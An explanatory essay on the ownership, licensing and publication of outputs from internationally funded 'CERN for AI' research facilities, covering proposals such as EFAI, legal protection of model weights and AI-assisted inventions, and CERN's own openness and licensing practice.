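# Who owns and who may use the results of internationally funded AI research

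## What a joint AI project would produce, and what has to be decided about it

A joint AI facility is a laboratory, company or partnership that several states jointly fund to do AI research. Scientists, think tanks and politicians have been proposing such facilities since at least 2017, usually under the name "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that European governments set up in Geneva after the Second World War. Supporters usually argue that training advanced models takes more computing power, money and specialist staff than a university, and perhaps a medium-sized country, can gather alone.

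A joint AI facility would produce models, methods, data and discoveries. Its founders would have to agree on who owns these outputs, who may use them and on what terms, and which to publish. CERN offers less guidance on these questions than its popularity as a model suggests. Its convention requires it to make its results public, which was easy to accept because there is no market for measurements of subatomic particles. A trained AI model is also a scientific result, but a company can sell it immediately and a criminal can misuse it.

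### What "CERN for AI" refers to

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, suggested the idea at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which later organized a debate about what the phrase means. People who used the phrase had not agreed on whether the facility should train frontier models (the most capable of their time), build socially useful applications, or do basic and safety research. They also had not agreed on whether it should be one site, a network or a shared fund.

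The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that have used the label "CERN for AI". This count comes second-hand, from a reply drafted with the AI model Claude under the essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. According to that reply, some people mean a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs, while others mean an international safety institute that tests models, a way to secure European computing capacity, or a project in which states build frontier models together.

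The proposals are at least that varied. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single facility that would take over frontier training runs and share out the models under the supervision of a separate monitoring agency. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, suggests that many countries and companies pool their resources in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, though he is not sure that it is the right overall plan. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a European version with a research structure modelled on ARPA, the American agency whose programme managers fund risky technology. Chatham House has used the label for a coordinated international effort on safer AI. Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, thinks scientists need their own institutional response to what AI companies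 are doing. Related plans go by other names. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, puts forward a Multilateral AI Research Institute from Stanford, and *A Joint International AI Lab*, by Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), discusses a laboratory.

These differences change what is at stake in ownership. If one facility did all the world's frontier training, its access rules would decide who had frontier models at all. A European newcomer would be in a much weaker position. The reply under the distraction essay puts such a lab two to three generations behind the leaders unless they pause. If that is right, its customers could already rent something better elsewhere, and the lab would gain little by keeping its models secret. The essay uses this to argue against the whole idea, saying that the politically realistic version would do little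 for safety, that the versions that would help are unrealistic, and that the real bottleneck is enforcement. That may be correct about safety, but states that set up a lab for industrial reasons would still have to divide what it makes.

### What exists in December 2026

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the nearest thing to a full joint facility. *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), published by the Élysée, the French presidency, describes an open, non-profit research lab with more than €1 billion to start. Private founding partners, including the German technology company Schwarz Digits and the chip maker AMD, have committed an initial €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that train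 AI models, equivalent to roughly 11,400 GPUs running continuously. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

EFAI's founders want open science, technological sovereignty for Europe and a new generation of European start-ups. In February, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, reported on an earlier plan, apparently for the same lab, that combined non-profit status with spin-out companies. These aims start to conflict once the lab produces something that can be owned. Publishing a model would let a firm in California use it as soon as a firm in Helsinki could, but reserving it for European start-ups would give up much of the openness.

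Most other European schemes share computing power rather than a model. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, and six countries are paying for LUMI-AI, a supercomputer that will be located in Finland (Stanciuc, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, 2026). In July the EU invited bids for seven large training centres (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Partners who share a computer have to divide its hours, which is much easier than dividing a model.

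Europe has already tried opposite rules for publicly funded models. OpenEuroLLM, a language-model project of a dozen universities and several companies, promised to make all its models, software and data fully open, according to ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley*. SPRIND, the German innovation agency, runs competitions in which the teams it funds "keep full ownership of what they build".

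Whether any of this deserves the name CERN is disputed. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that none of the Commission's initiatives does, and cites a list by Cairne, a European confederation of AI laboratories, of what made CERN succeed. CERN is founded on a treaty and funded only with public money, so private interests have no influence over its decisions. EFAI does not meet the second condition, because it is designed to include €800 million of private money.

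### The outputs, one by one

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make a model work. Training may cost hundreds of millions of euros, but the weights fit in a file that costs practically nothing to copy. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away the safeguards its makers built in. If one more member receives the weights, the others lose only their exclusivity, but nobody can undo the transfer. A facility that publishes open weights, which anyone may download, cannot recall them if it later learns that the model is more dangerous than its testers thought. The main decision about weights is therefore who should ever receive a copy.

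Code looks more like ordinary property, though little of it will belong to the facility alone. Engineers build on open-source libraries, which come with license conditions, and on partner companies' programs. After two years of joint work, it can be hard to tell who contributed which part.

A facility may have permission to use training data but no right to pass it on. A hospital that lets researchers train on its patient records, for example, has not agreed to have them sent to every member state. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* lists cross-border data flows alongside intellectual property among the practical concerns a shared project has to manage.

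Publishing a paper that explains a method ends any trade secret in that method. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. In most countries, publication also rules out a later patent. Someone therefore needs the power to delay a paper while a partner files for protection or a safety reviewer reads it. Someone also has to limit the delay so that it can't be used to suppress the paper.

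Much of what a laboratory learns is never written down, such as which settings make a long training run unstable, or which promising ideas failed and why. When staff leave, they take this know-how with them. The Centre for Future Generations suggests research teams of mixed nationality and affiliation, and points to CERN, whose researchers include more than 100 nationalities. Such teams would probably share know-how among the member countries better than any contract could. But CERN has only about 25 member states, so most of those nationalities belong to non-member countries. That is a strength in physics, but a problem for a facility that wants to keep its methods among those who paid for it. The founders could restrict what researchers did after leaving, but the researchers would still know the methods.

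The last kind of output, discoveries made with or by the models, includes several different things. A drug candidate may be worth a patent. A flaw in widely used software is most useful to attackers in the days before the software's maintainers repair it, so the facility would have to tell the maintainers before its own members. Nobody can own a mathematical proof. Copyright covers its wording, but anyone may use the theorem. A facility can still decide when to announce a proof, how to explain it and whom to credit, and people care a great deal about these decisions. Koukoulopoulos wrote his appeal after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and he cites the controversy over how the company had obtained and released it.

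### Owning, licensing, using and keeping secret

Debates about "sharing" a model tend to conflate four things that can be separate. The table lists them for a set of model weights.

| | What it gives the holder | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | The right to use, alter, sell and license the weights, and to act against misuse, so far as the law recognises such a right | Sale, or expiry of the legal right |
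| Licence | Whatever uses the terms allow, often with a copy of the weights | Expiry or breach, though the copy may survive |
| Hosted access | Use of the model on the facility's own computers, without ever holding the weights | The facility closes the account |
| Secrecy | Control over who knows or holds the weights at all | One leak, or publication |

A small member state could own two per cent of a facility and get nothing from its models because it lacks the computers to run them or a contract to use them. A university in a country that paid nothing could still have excellent hosted access. RAISE, a European Commission scheme for AI in science, works in roughly this way. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind are among the organisations that have pledged support, and contributions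 can be access to advanced models, computing capacity or software licences. Researchers can do a great deal with such contributions without owning any part of a model.

A laboratory can keep secret something it could never own, such as a proof. Ownership is a weak substitute for secrecy, because how far the law protects model weights is unsettled, and even clear title would help little against a copy on a server in a country whose courts ignore that title.

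Customers with hosted access don't receive a model's weights, but they can still copy part of its capability by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, a technique called distillation. A facility that sells access has to watch for this, which gets harder as it gains customers.

### What partners bring and what they make together

Contracts for joint research separate background IP, the intellectual property that a participant already held and brings into the project, from foreground IP, which the project creates. The agreement behind ITER, the international fusion reactor, calls foreground IP "generated" IP.

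Suppose a company brings a secret training method to a joint facility, and the method cuts the computing needed for a run by 30 per cent. While training a model there, a mixed team finds a refinement that raises the saving to 40 per cent. The method is background and stays with the company. The refinement and the finished model's weights are foreground, and the founding agreement determines who owns them.

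A member state may then want to train the next version at home. Its rights in the foreground cover the refinement but not the company's underlying method, so unless the company also licensed its background, the state has paid for an improvement it cannot use. If the agreement requires such a licence, the company must disclose its most valuable secret to every member, and possibly to competitors that those members favour, so it may well decline to join. Running the finished model is less of a problem, since that usually requires the weights and some code but not the method that produced them. A company could therefore accept generous terms for using the model but refuse any for retraining it.

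CERN itself may soon have to sort out a case like this. *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CERN signed a statement of intent with the French AI company Mistral in October 2026 to build a model of particle physics, trained on billions of simulated collisions. CERN's existing simulations and Mistral's existing training methods would be background, and the new model would be foreground.

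### Four answers, and where they part

Some argue that the facility should publish its outputs for everyone, because the public paid for them and knowledge does the most good when it is free. Others favour a member-only licence, which lets only the participating states, and often their firms, use the outputs. States could also run the results as a jointly owned business that keeps the weights and sells hosted access to them. Those who worry most about misuse argue for restricted release, in which the facility withholds a result that could do serious harm or gives it only to vetted recipients. A facility might well combine these approaches by publishing its papers, licensing its code and withholding its most capable weights.

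One disagreement is over whether companies would join. Private firms have most of the experience in training frontier models, and a plan like Brundage's relies on their resources. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that merging the leading labs would be far harder than creating a new institution, and that even Mistral would resist being folded into a consortium. The two founding partners that the Élysée names for EFAI sell chips and computing services. Open models threaten neither business, and more use of AI probably helps both, so their readiness to join is little evidence of what a company that makes its money selling its own models would accept.

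People who want to publish the results and people who want to restrict them also disagree about diffusion, the spread of a capability beyond its intended users, or to everyone. Diffusion is largely why the first group wants to publish, but the second group considers it the main danger and may fear a licence to twenty governments and their firms nearly as much as a public download. Much depends on whether the facility's models are ahead of what anyone can already get, which its founders cannot determine by treaty.

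They also disagree about what contributors are owed. A finance ministry that pays a tenth of the bill will want to show something for it, but if the results are published free, its taxpayers get no more than anyone else's. Some international projects partly address this with geographic return, a rule that contracts go to each member's firms roughly in proportion to what that member contributed. The rule works for buildings and hardware but has no obvious counterpart for a file of weights. It also requires knowing how much each member contributed, which is harder when some provide money and others provide data, staff or GPU hours.

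## What the law allows a joint project to own

The founders of a joint facility can write into their agreement that the facility owns every model it trains, but the agreement binds only those who sign it. The facility can stop an outsider from using a model only if some national law gives it the right to. Legislatures designed the available rights for books, databases, inventions and business secrets, and most of them fit model weights badly.

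### Copyright in weights

Copyright would be the most convenient right, because it arises without registration in nearly every country, lasts for decades and binds people who have no contract with the project. But it requires a human author. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that most model weights fail this test under US law, because engineers choose the data and the training method but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The US Copyright Office compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client who gives instructions to an artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits engineers who set up a training run equally well. They also object that US copyright excludes processes and methods of operation, which weights arguably are, since a computer uses them to turn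 an input into an output.

The best reply compares weights to ordinary software. Companies ship programs as object code, strings of ones and zeros that people can't read, and US courts treat copying it as infringement, so it is fair to ask why weights should not get the same protection. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a mechanical translation of source code that a programmer wrote, while weights are not a translation of any human-written text. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a legal blog post on the European position, is more open to the idea that high-level control of training could amount to authorship. It treats the objection that weights are functional as harder to overcome, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that expression dictated by technical function is not original.

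Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a lawyers' guide whose US chapter comes from the firm Sidley Austin, reports that no US decision had squarely established copyright in weights by the middle of the year. Earlier in 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture whose owner had listed an AI system as its only author. *The Founders' Case for Human Authorship in the Age of AI* (Kilgour, 2026) explains that the Copyright Office can therefore keep its human authorship requirement.

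Britain, unusually, protects computer-generated works that have no human author. Section 9(3) of its copyright act treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for such a work as its author. A laboratory that organised a training run could try to claim copyright in the weights on this basis, though it would still have to show that a file of weights is the kind of work the act covers. In *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, RPC expects the government to remove the provision, so it would be a poor basis for ownership claims by a facility meant to last decades.

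Copyright can also work against the facility. In November 2025 a Munich court held that a model whose parameters had memorised a work contained a reproduction of it. Days earlier, the High Court in London had rejected Getty Images' claim that the image model Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the pictures. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* compares the two rulings. The London ruling was under appeal when the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* appeared in March 2026. If the split lasts, a facility could lawfully give a model's weights to a member in one country but face an injunction for giving the same weights to a member in another.

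The software that runs a model probably qualifies for copyright. But the copyright helps little because, as Henderson and Lemley point out, the software is fairly simple and users can swap in a different program.

### Database right and unfair competition

The EU has a separate right for people who invest substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. It lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment in changing the contents can start a new term. If the right covered weights, the facility could object when anyone extracted or redistributed a substantial part of them, perhaps even inside a fine-tuned version.

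The Wolters Kluwer post argues that a file of model weights could be protected as a database. The Court of Justice has read "database" broadly enough to include a topographical map, and anyone can look up an individual number in a file of weights. The harder problem is that the court counts money spent on collecting existing material but not money spent on creating new material, and training looks like creation. The post replies that training structures information already present in the data, so the cost is an investment in presenting that information. This argument is ingenious but probably too generous. The court also requires the items in a database to keep their value when separated, and a single weight has no use outside its model.

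Only EU-based persons and companies can hold the right. A laboratory incorporated in Finland would qualify. An organisation created by treaty, with some members outside the EU, might not count as a company of any EU state, so its founders would be wise to settle this before relying on the right.

Unfair competition law offers another route to protection in China. In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, against a firm whose app turned photographs into cartoon characters similar to Douyin's. According to the National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court found that the two models had nearly identical architecture and parameters, and that the defendant had offered no evidence of substantial differences. It refused to protect the model by copyright but held that the copying was unfair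 competition, because Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained market benefits from it. A non-profit facility that gives its models away would find it harder to show that it had lost a competitive advantage.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law suits weights much better, because protection does not depend on whether they have an author or what kind of thing they are. In the United States, information qualifies if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out, and if its holder takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. EU law uses nearly the same test, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) requires members to protect undisclosed information in a similar way. Chambers lists weights, training data, architectures and "negative know-how", the knowledge of what failed, as candidates for this protection, which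 has no fixed term.

Trade secret protection depends on the holder taking reasonable measures to keep the information secret, which for AI include encryption, tiered access, monitoring for bulk extraction and procedures for departing staff. A single company can impose these on its own employees, but a facility that sends weights to twelve member states has to impose them on ministries, universities and firms in each one. A court may ask what the facility did when one of them was careless. The agreement should also say who may sue, because EU law gives the claim to whoever lawfully controls the secret, and that could be the facility and several of its members at once.

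The right also has a large gap, because it does not stop a competitor from developing the same thing independently or reverse engineering a product. Distillation may be allowed as reverse engineering, though Henderson and Lemley are unsure that it counts as such in the traditional sense. Mayer Brown's *Developing an IP Strategy for Protecting AI Assets and Outputs* cites recent precedent that points the other way, treating automated scraping of more information than a human could collect as an "improper means" of obtaining a secret. A facility that offers hosted access therefore can't be sure whether the right protects it against distillation.

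### Patents on methods

A patent is the only strong right in this area that does not depend on secrecy. It binds everyone in the country that grants it, including people who had the same idea independently, usually for up to 20 years from filing. A method of training or running a model may qualify, but the weights alone are unlikely to, because a list of numbers does not fit any category of thing that can be patented under US law.

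US courts are strict about such claims. In *Recentive v. Fox*, the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held that applying generic machine learning to a new field is not eligible for a patent unless the patent improves the machine learning itself. The Patent Office has become more receptive, and in its 2025 decision in *Ex parte Desjardins* it told examiners to ask whether a claim improves how a computer works. The Federal Circuit's stricter rules still stand, because on 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to that court's approach to computer-related inventions (Brachmann 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*). A mixed team that cut the computing needed for a training run would have to claim the specific technique it used. According to Chambers, better speed or efficiency is not enough.

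In return for a patent, an applicant must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. Chambers contrasts two applications before the US patent appeal board. The board rejected one that revealed neither the algorithm nor how it produced its scores, and upheld another that gave the type of model, its inputs and outputs, and how to train it. A rival who reads a published application can use the method in any country where the facility has not filed. Even where it has filed, the facility may never find out that rivals are infringing, because they train their models in private. Companies therefore tend to patent selected improvements and keep the rest secret.

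### Contract

A contract can restrict the use of something that nobody owns, but only for the people who agreed to it. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contract drafting the last real line of defence for weights. Contracts are the most adaptable defence, because a licence can cap the number of copies, require a secure server, forbid distillation and fix the sum payable for a breach.

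In the US, federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, some claims under state law, including contract claims that in effect recreate copyright. Courts disagree about how far this goes. In 1996 one federal appeals court held in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* that an agreement between two parties is not equivalent to copyright and so is not preempted. In 2022 another rejected as preempted a claim by Genius, a song-lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and Henderson and Lemley consider its situation almost exactly the same as that of a company that forbids customers to train models on answers the company doesn't own.

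This matters less for a joint facility than for a chatbot company. In a 2024 case about scraping posts from X, a judge rejected claims based on the site's standard terms but distinguished those terms from a deal negotiated between sophisticated parties. A licence that a facility's lawyers negotiated with a member's industrial firm looks like such a deal. The click-through terms shown to thousands of researchers with hosted access would more closely resemble X's standard terms, and a clause in them against building competing models could also face antitrust objections.

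### Discoveries made by models

Patent law also applies to a drug candidate or battery design that comes out of the facility, and the question is whether a person invented it. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested this by filing applications around the world for a food container and an emergency light, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The European Patent Office's board of appeal refused them in 2021, holding that an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. In the United States, the Federal Circuit held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only natural persons can be inventors. The UK Supreme Court agreed under British law in December 2023 and added that owning the machine did not entitle Thaler to patents on what it produced. South Africa granted a patent, but its patent office does not examine whether applications meet the substantive requirements.

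These rulings exclude AI inventors but not inventions made with AI. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed Thaler to name himself as the inventor while mentioning that he had prompted DABUS. The US Patent Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which replaced guidance from the year before, similarly treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test of conception. A human must have formed a definite idea of the complete, working invention, with a particular solution in mind. A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The office also will not let a US application take its filing date from a foreign one that names only an AI tool as inventor.

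The rule that an inventor must be human had not changed by September 2026. Chambers describes this rule for the United States, and *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi, 2026) reports that US, EU and Indian law all have it.

Suppose a chemist at the facility asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme. The model proposes a structure, designs the tests and sends them to an automated laboratory, and the chemist reads the result. She began with a goal, but the US guidance does not address whether she conceived the invention by reading and understanding the result. Chambers warns that there may be no valid inventor when a system proposes the experiments, selects the parameters and generates the solutions by itself.

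Her application might well succeed anyway, because the US office presumes that the named inventors are the real ones, and the European office does not check. The weakness would come out later, if the facility sued a manufacturer and the manufacturer's lawyers obtained the prompts and logs. Patents from autonomous research are therefore most at risk where the models do most of the research. Keeping good records of what people contributed would help, but only if they did contribute.

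Inventorship also determines ownership, which starts with the inventors and usually passes to their employers by contract. A team seconded from four countries can therefore produce a patent with four owners unless the facility's agreement assigns it elsewhere. Without an inventor, no one has title to assign. The facility can still keep the molecule secret for a while, or publish it. Publication would count against anyone else's later patent application, because a disclosure does not need a human author to be prior art.

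No one can own a theorem or a scientific fact, however it was found. The European Patent Convention excludes discoveries, scientific theories and mathematical methods as such from patents, and US courts exclude laws of nature and abstract ideas. One reason is that a fact was true before anyone found it, so the finder did not make it. Another is that a patent on an idea would cover every later use of it. In 1972 the US Supreme Court refused a patent on a way of converting one kind of binary number into another because it would in effect have covered the algorithm itself. A joint facility could not own a theorem about error-correcting codes even if one of its mathematicians had proved it by hand. It might patent a radio receiver that uses the theorem, provided a human conceived the receiver.

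### How an intergovernmental organisation holds rights

Someone has to hold these rights and go to court over them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized AI powers and cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents, but the two are very different in law. Airbus is a company under national and EU law, so any court knows how to deal with it. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation whose convention gives it legal personality in the territory of its member states, so it can sign contracts, own property and sue in its own name there.

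A non-member state has made no such promise, but its courts may still recognise the organisation as a legal person. In 1991 Britain's highest court allowed the Arab Monetary Fund to sue in England, although Britain was not a member, because the law of the United Arab Emirates had made the fund a legal person. A joint facility could avoid a dispute over recognition by having an ordinary company registered in a member state hold its patents and contracts.

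Intergovernmental organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits in their member states, so that no single government can control them through its courts. The immunity would protect the facility from some claims over its training data. But a company thinking of contributing a secret method would want to know where it could sue if the secret got out. Organisations usually solve this problem by accepting arbitration in their contracts. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, under which national courts enforce arbitration awards.

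Arbitration works only between parties who agreed to it, and the organisation has no court of its own for claims against anyone else. The International Court of Justice does not hear claims against companies, and only governments can bring disputes under TRIPS to the World Trade Organization. The organisation must apply to national patent offices and sue in national courts. If it sues, the court can generally also hear related counterclaims against it, including a claim that its patent is invalid.

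### A leak, worked through

Suppose the facility licenses its weights to a robotics firm in Finland, which is a member. The licence requires the firm to keep the weights on a secure server and forbids it from sharing them. An engineer at the firm copies the weights to a public website, and a company in California, which is not a member, downloads them and sells access to the model.

The facility's best claim is against the Finnish firm. It has to prove only that the firm broke its promise to keep the weights safe, not that the facility owns them, and an arbitrator can order the firm to pay. If the licence fixed the sum in advance, nobody has to calculate the loss. The facility can also end the licence. It has a trade secret claim against the engineer too, but the engineer probably cannot pay much and may face prosecution.

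The Californian company never signed anything, so the contract claim does not apply to it. A copyright claim over the weights would probably fail for lack of a human author. Takedown notices to the websites hosting the file rely on copyright, so they are weaker too. Meta sent such notices in 2023 after the weights of its first LLaMA model spread beyond the researchers approved to receive them. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. The EU database right, even if it covers weights, does not apply in California.

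That leaves trade secret law, where the outcome depends on timing. If the company downloaded the file in the first days, when it knew or should have known that somebody had taken it, a US court could order it to stop using the file and pay damages. If it came across the file a year later on dozens of sites, the information may no longer be secret. A California appeal court faced this problem in 2004, when the body that licenses DVD encryption tried to stop a man from posting a program that broke it. The court held that a brief or obscure appearance online does not necessarily destroy a secret, but this one had spread so widely that an injunction was no longer justified. The facility would have to find the leak and get to court within days or weeks.

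If the facility had a US patent on the way the model runs, it could sue the company no matter how the company got the file. But the patent would cover only that method, and the company might be able to run the model another way.

In other countries the facility would depend on local trade secret law and the willingness of local courts to apply it. The Beijing ruling suggests that a court outside the membership may protect a model against copying even without copyright, at least for a business that has lost something to a competitor. Members could also act at their own borders. Under EU law, the holder of a trade secret can object to imported goods that benefit significantly from its theft, if the importer knew or should have known about the theft. A robot containing the model might count as such goods, but a subscription to a model running in California would be much harder to bring under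 this rule.

### What publication ends

Exclusive control of a model's weights seems to rest mainly on secrecy and contract, and publishing the weights mostly ends it. The British rule on computer-generated works and the EU database right might also protect them, but the British rule will probably be repealed, and no facility should rely on the database right. Once the facility has published the weights, no recipient is misusing a secret. Licence terms bind people who click to accept them, but others soon repost open models with the terms changed or missing.

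The same weakness affects an argument for building a joint facility. Abecassis and colleagues warn states against relying on foreign open models, partly because of licences such as Meta's, which rules out most military uses. If Henderson and Lemley are right, a state that already has a copy of the model has less to fear from such a licence than Abecassis and colleagues suppose. The main risks to the state are that the owner may switch off hosted models or not release future versions.

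However, a facility that publishes its work gives up control only over what it publishes. A paper can disclose a method while the weights stay on a guarded server. A facility that publishes its weights still controls the data, the training code and the record of failed attempts, which it needs to build the next model. Any patents it filed beforehand remain in force.

Publishing a model with conditions on its use is harder. Founders could write a ban on weapons work into the licence, but it would do little to bind anyone who got the file second-hand. Henderson and Lemley would leave such prohibitions to legislation. Each member's parliament would then have to pass the ban, which in most cases would apply only within that member's territory.

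## Publish the results for everyone

Some people think a facility should let anyone download its models, along with the code and as much of the training data as it has the right to share. A facility that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over them. *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), an essay from the French think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques, defines open models as those freely available to use, study, modify and share.

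The simplest argument for publishing the results is that the public has already paid for them. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, want governments to fund and run AI models so that public money produces public benefit "rather than private capture". They add that models learn from the shared culture of the internet, so the public has supplied much of the training data as well as the money.

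Sharing also doesn't use a model up. If a hospital in Warsaw adapts a published model to summarise patient records, a school in Lisbon can still use the same model the next day. Once states have paid for the training, charging for copies mostly shuts out people it would cost almost nothing to supply. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) argues on these grounds that frontier models can bring society far more than they earn for a private owner, so the market will produce too few of them and restrict access to them too much.

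This reasoning applies to the model file but not to the computers needed to run it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) calls weights on their own "inert", since somebody still has to run and adapt them. The Lisbon school would probably need hosted access, which costs money each time a pupil asks a question. Publication therefore helps well-equipped users first, unless the facility or a government also runs the model for everyone else.

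Outsiders can check published work if enough of it is released. *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), an openPetition petition by LAION, a German non-profit that releases open AI datasets, argues that researchers need the training data to understand what a model has learned, and that they can't find this out through the interfaces companies sell. For example, researchers have to search the data to tell whether a model solved a mathematics test or was trained on the answers. According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on an EU-funded model, developers commonly release weights but disclose little about the training. If the purpose of publishing is to let outsiders check the work, developers therefore need to release much more than the weights.

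Finally, publication makes it hard for one member or one buyer to take exclusive control of the results. Tan and colleagues give the example of Silo AI, a Finnish company that had used Finnish and EU supercomputers before AMD bought it in 2024. AMD is now a founding partner of EFAI. A buyer acquires a laboratory's staff and future models, but it cannot take back what the laboratory has already published.

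A government can't easily switch off a published model either. In June 2026, as Brookings recounts, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the controls were lifted. A country that runs downloaded weights on its own computers doesn't face this risk, whether the weights are public or licensed only to members. The episode therefore supports having a copy, but not necessarily giving one to everybody.

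### What CERN publishes

Supporters of open AI research often cite CERN as a precedent. Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars CERN from military work and, in the same sentence, requires it to publish its experimental and theoretical findings or make them "generally available" in some other way. CERN owes the duty to share its findings to everyone, not only to its members. Article III requires members to help scientific information circulate, but lets each member withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security.

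In practice, CERN releases some of its data late and some not at all. CERN (2020) adopted an open data policy for the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, its largest accelerator. Anyone can read the papers free of charge when they appear. The experiments aim to start releasing research-grade data, with copyright waived, within five years of the end of each run. They may hold data back while their own analyses continue, and they release the full sets of this data only when the collaboration closes. They do not release the full raw data, which outsiders could not use without enormous computing resources and detailed knowledge of the detectors. CERN also warns outside scientists that they will lack the tacit knowledge the teams have built up over decades.

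Jamie Boyd, a CERN physicist who helped to draft the policy, explains in the Swiss Academy of Sciences' *Particle physics for everyone* that the five-year delay keeps CERN's researchers from being "deprived of the fruits of their labour". Five years is a reasonable head start in a field where one collider runs for decades, but a five-year-old language model would be of little use to anyone. A joint AI facility could give its own researchers, or its members, a head start of a few months and then publish everything.

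### How CERN released the Web

Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web at CERN. On 30 April 1993 CERN put three pieces of Web software into the public domain: a basic browser, a basic server and a library of common code. It gave up "all intellectual property rights to this code" and allowed anyone to use, copy, change and distribute it. According to CERN's own timeline, the decision had an immediate effect on the Web's spread. By late 1993 there were more than 500 known web servers, and the Web made up 1 per cent of internet traffic. CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) suggests that the release arguably followed from the Convention's duty of openness.

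CERN kept the copyright in the next version. CERN's *Licensing the Web* explains that François Flückiger, who took over the technical team when Berners-Lee left in 1994, had realised that a company could turn public-domain software into a proprietary product and deny its users the freedoms that CERN had meant them to have. In November 1994 he therefore announced that CERN would license the new server software to everyone at no cost instead of giving up its rights. Users could still change the software and release their own versions on any terms, as long as they credited CERN.

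CERN later decided this licence was also too loose, because companies could keep their improvements to themselves. It now recommends copyleft licences for most of its free software. Anyone who distributes a modified version of copyleft software must pass on the source code and the rights they received.

A joint AI facility might not be able to follow CERN's move after 1993 from the public domain to copyleft, at least for its model weights. Copyleft gives permission on a condition, and users need that permission only if they would otherwise infringe a copyright. If Henderson and Lemley are right that nobody holds copyright in most model weights, a company that obtains a published model second-hand can ignore the condition. The facility could still use copyleft for its code, but its weights might be in the public domain in practice, whatever licence came with them.

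### What CERN keeps

CERN gives away only some of what it produces. Building accelerators and detectors produces magnets, chips, software and know-how that firms outside physics want. Under its *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020), CERN normally keeps ownership of this technology and decides case by case how to pass it on.

CERN staff who develop something with potential outside particle physics should report it to CERN's knowledge transfer experts and not make it public until they have decided how to protect it. CERN tells inventors within four weeks whether it will seek a patent. It applies only if the invention has commercial potential and a patent would make it easier to transfer or more attractive to companies. CERN doesn't apply for patents on most inventions, and its *Intellectual Property Management* describes patents as a very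 small part of its knowledge transfer.

Companies normally get CERN's technology through written licences, priced to give CERN a "fair share" of the revenue. A licence can be exclusive, for instance when a firm must invest heavily to bring a product to market. The firm keeps its exclusivity only if it exploits the technology, and CERN keeps the right to use it freely for its own science. CERN reports signing 89 knowledge transfer contracts in 2025, of which 28 were licences and 32 were for collaborative research. Industry was by far the most common type of partner.

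CERN's policy gives preference to industry established in its member states, but the states do not receive a share of the net revenue from licences. That money stays inside CERN and goes to the team and the department that developed the technology, up to annual limits, and to a fund for further transfers. When earning money conflicts with spreading a technology, CERN gives priority to spreading it.

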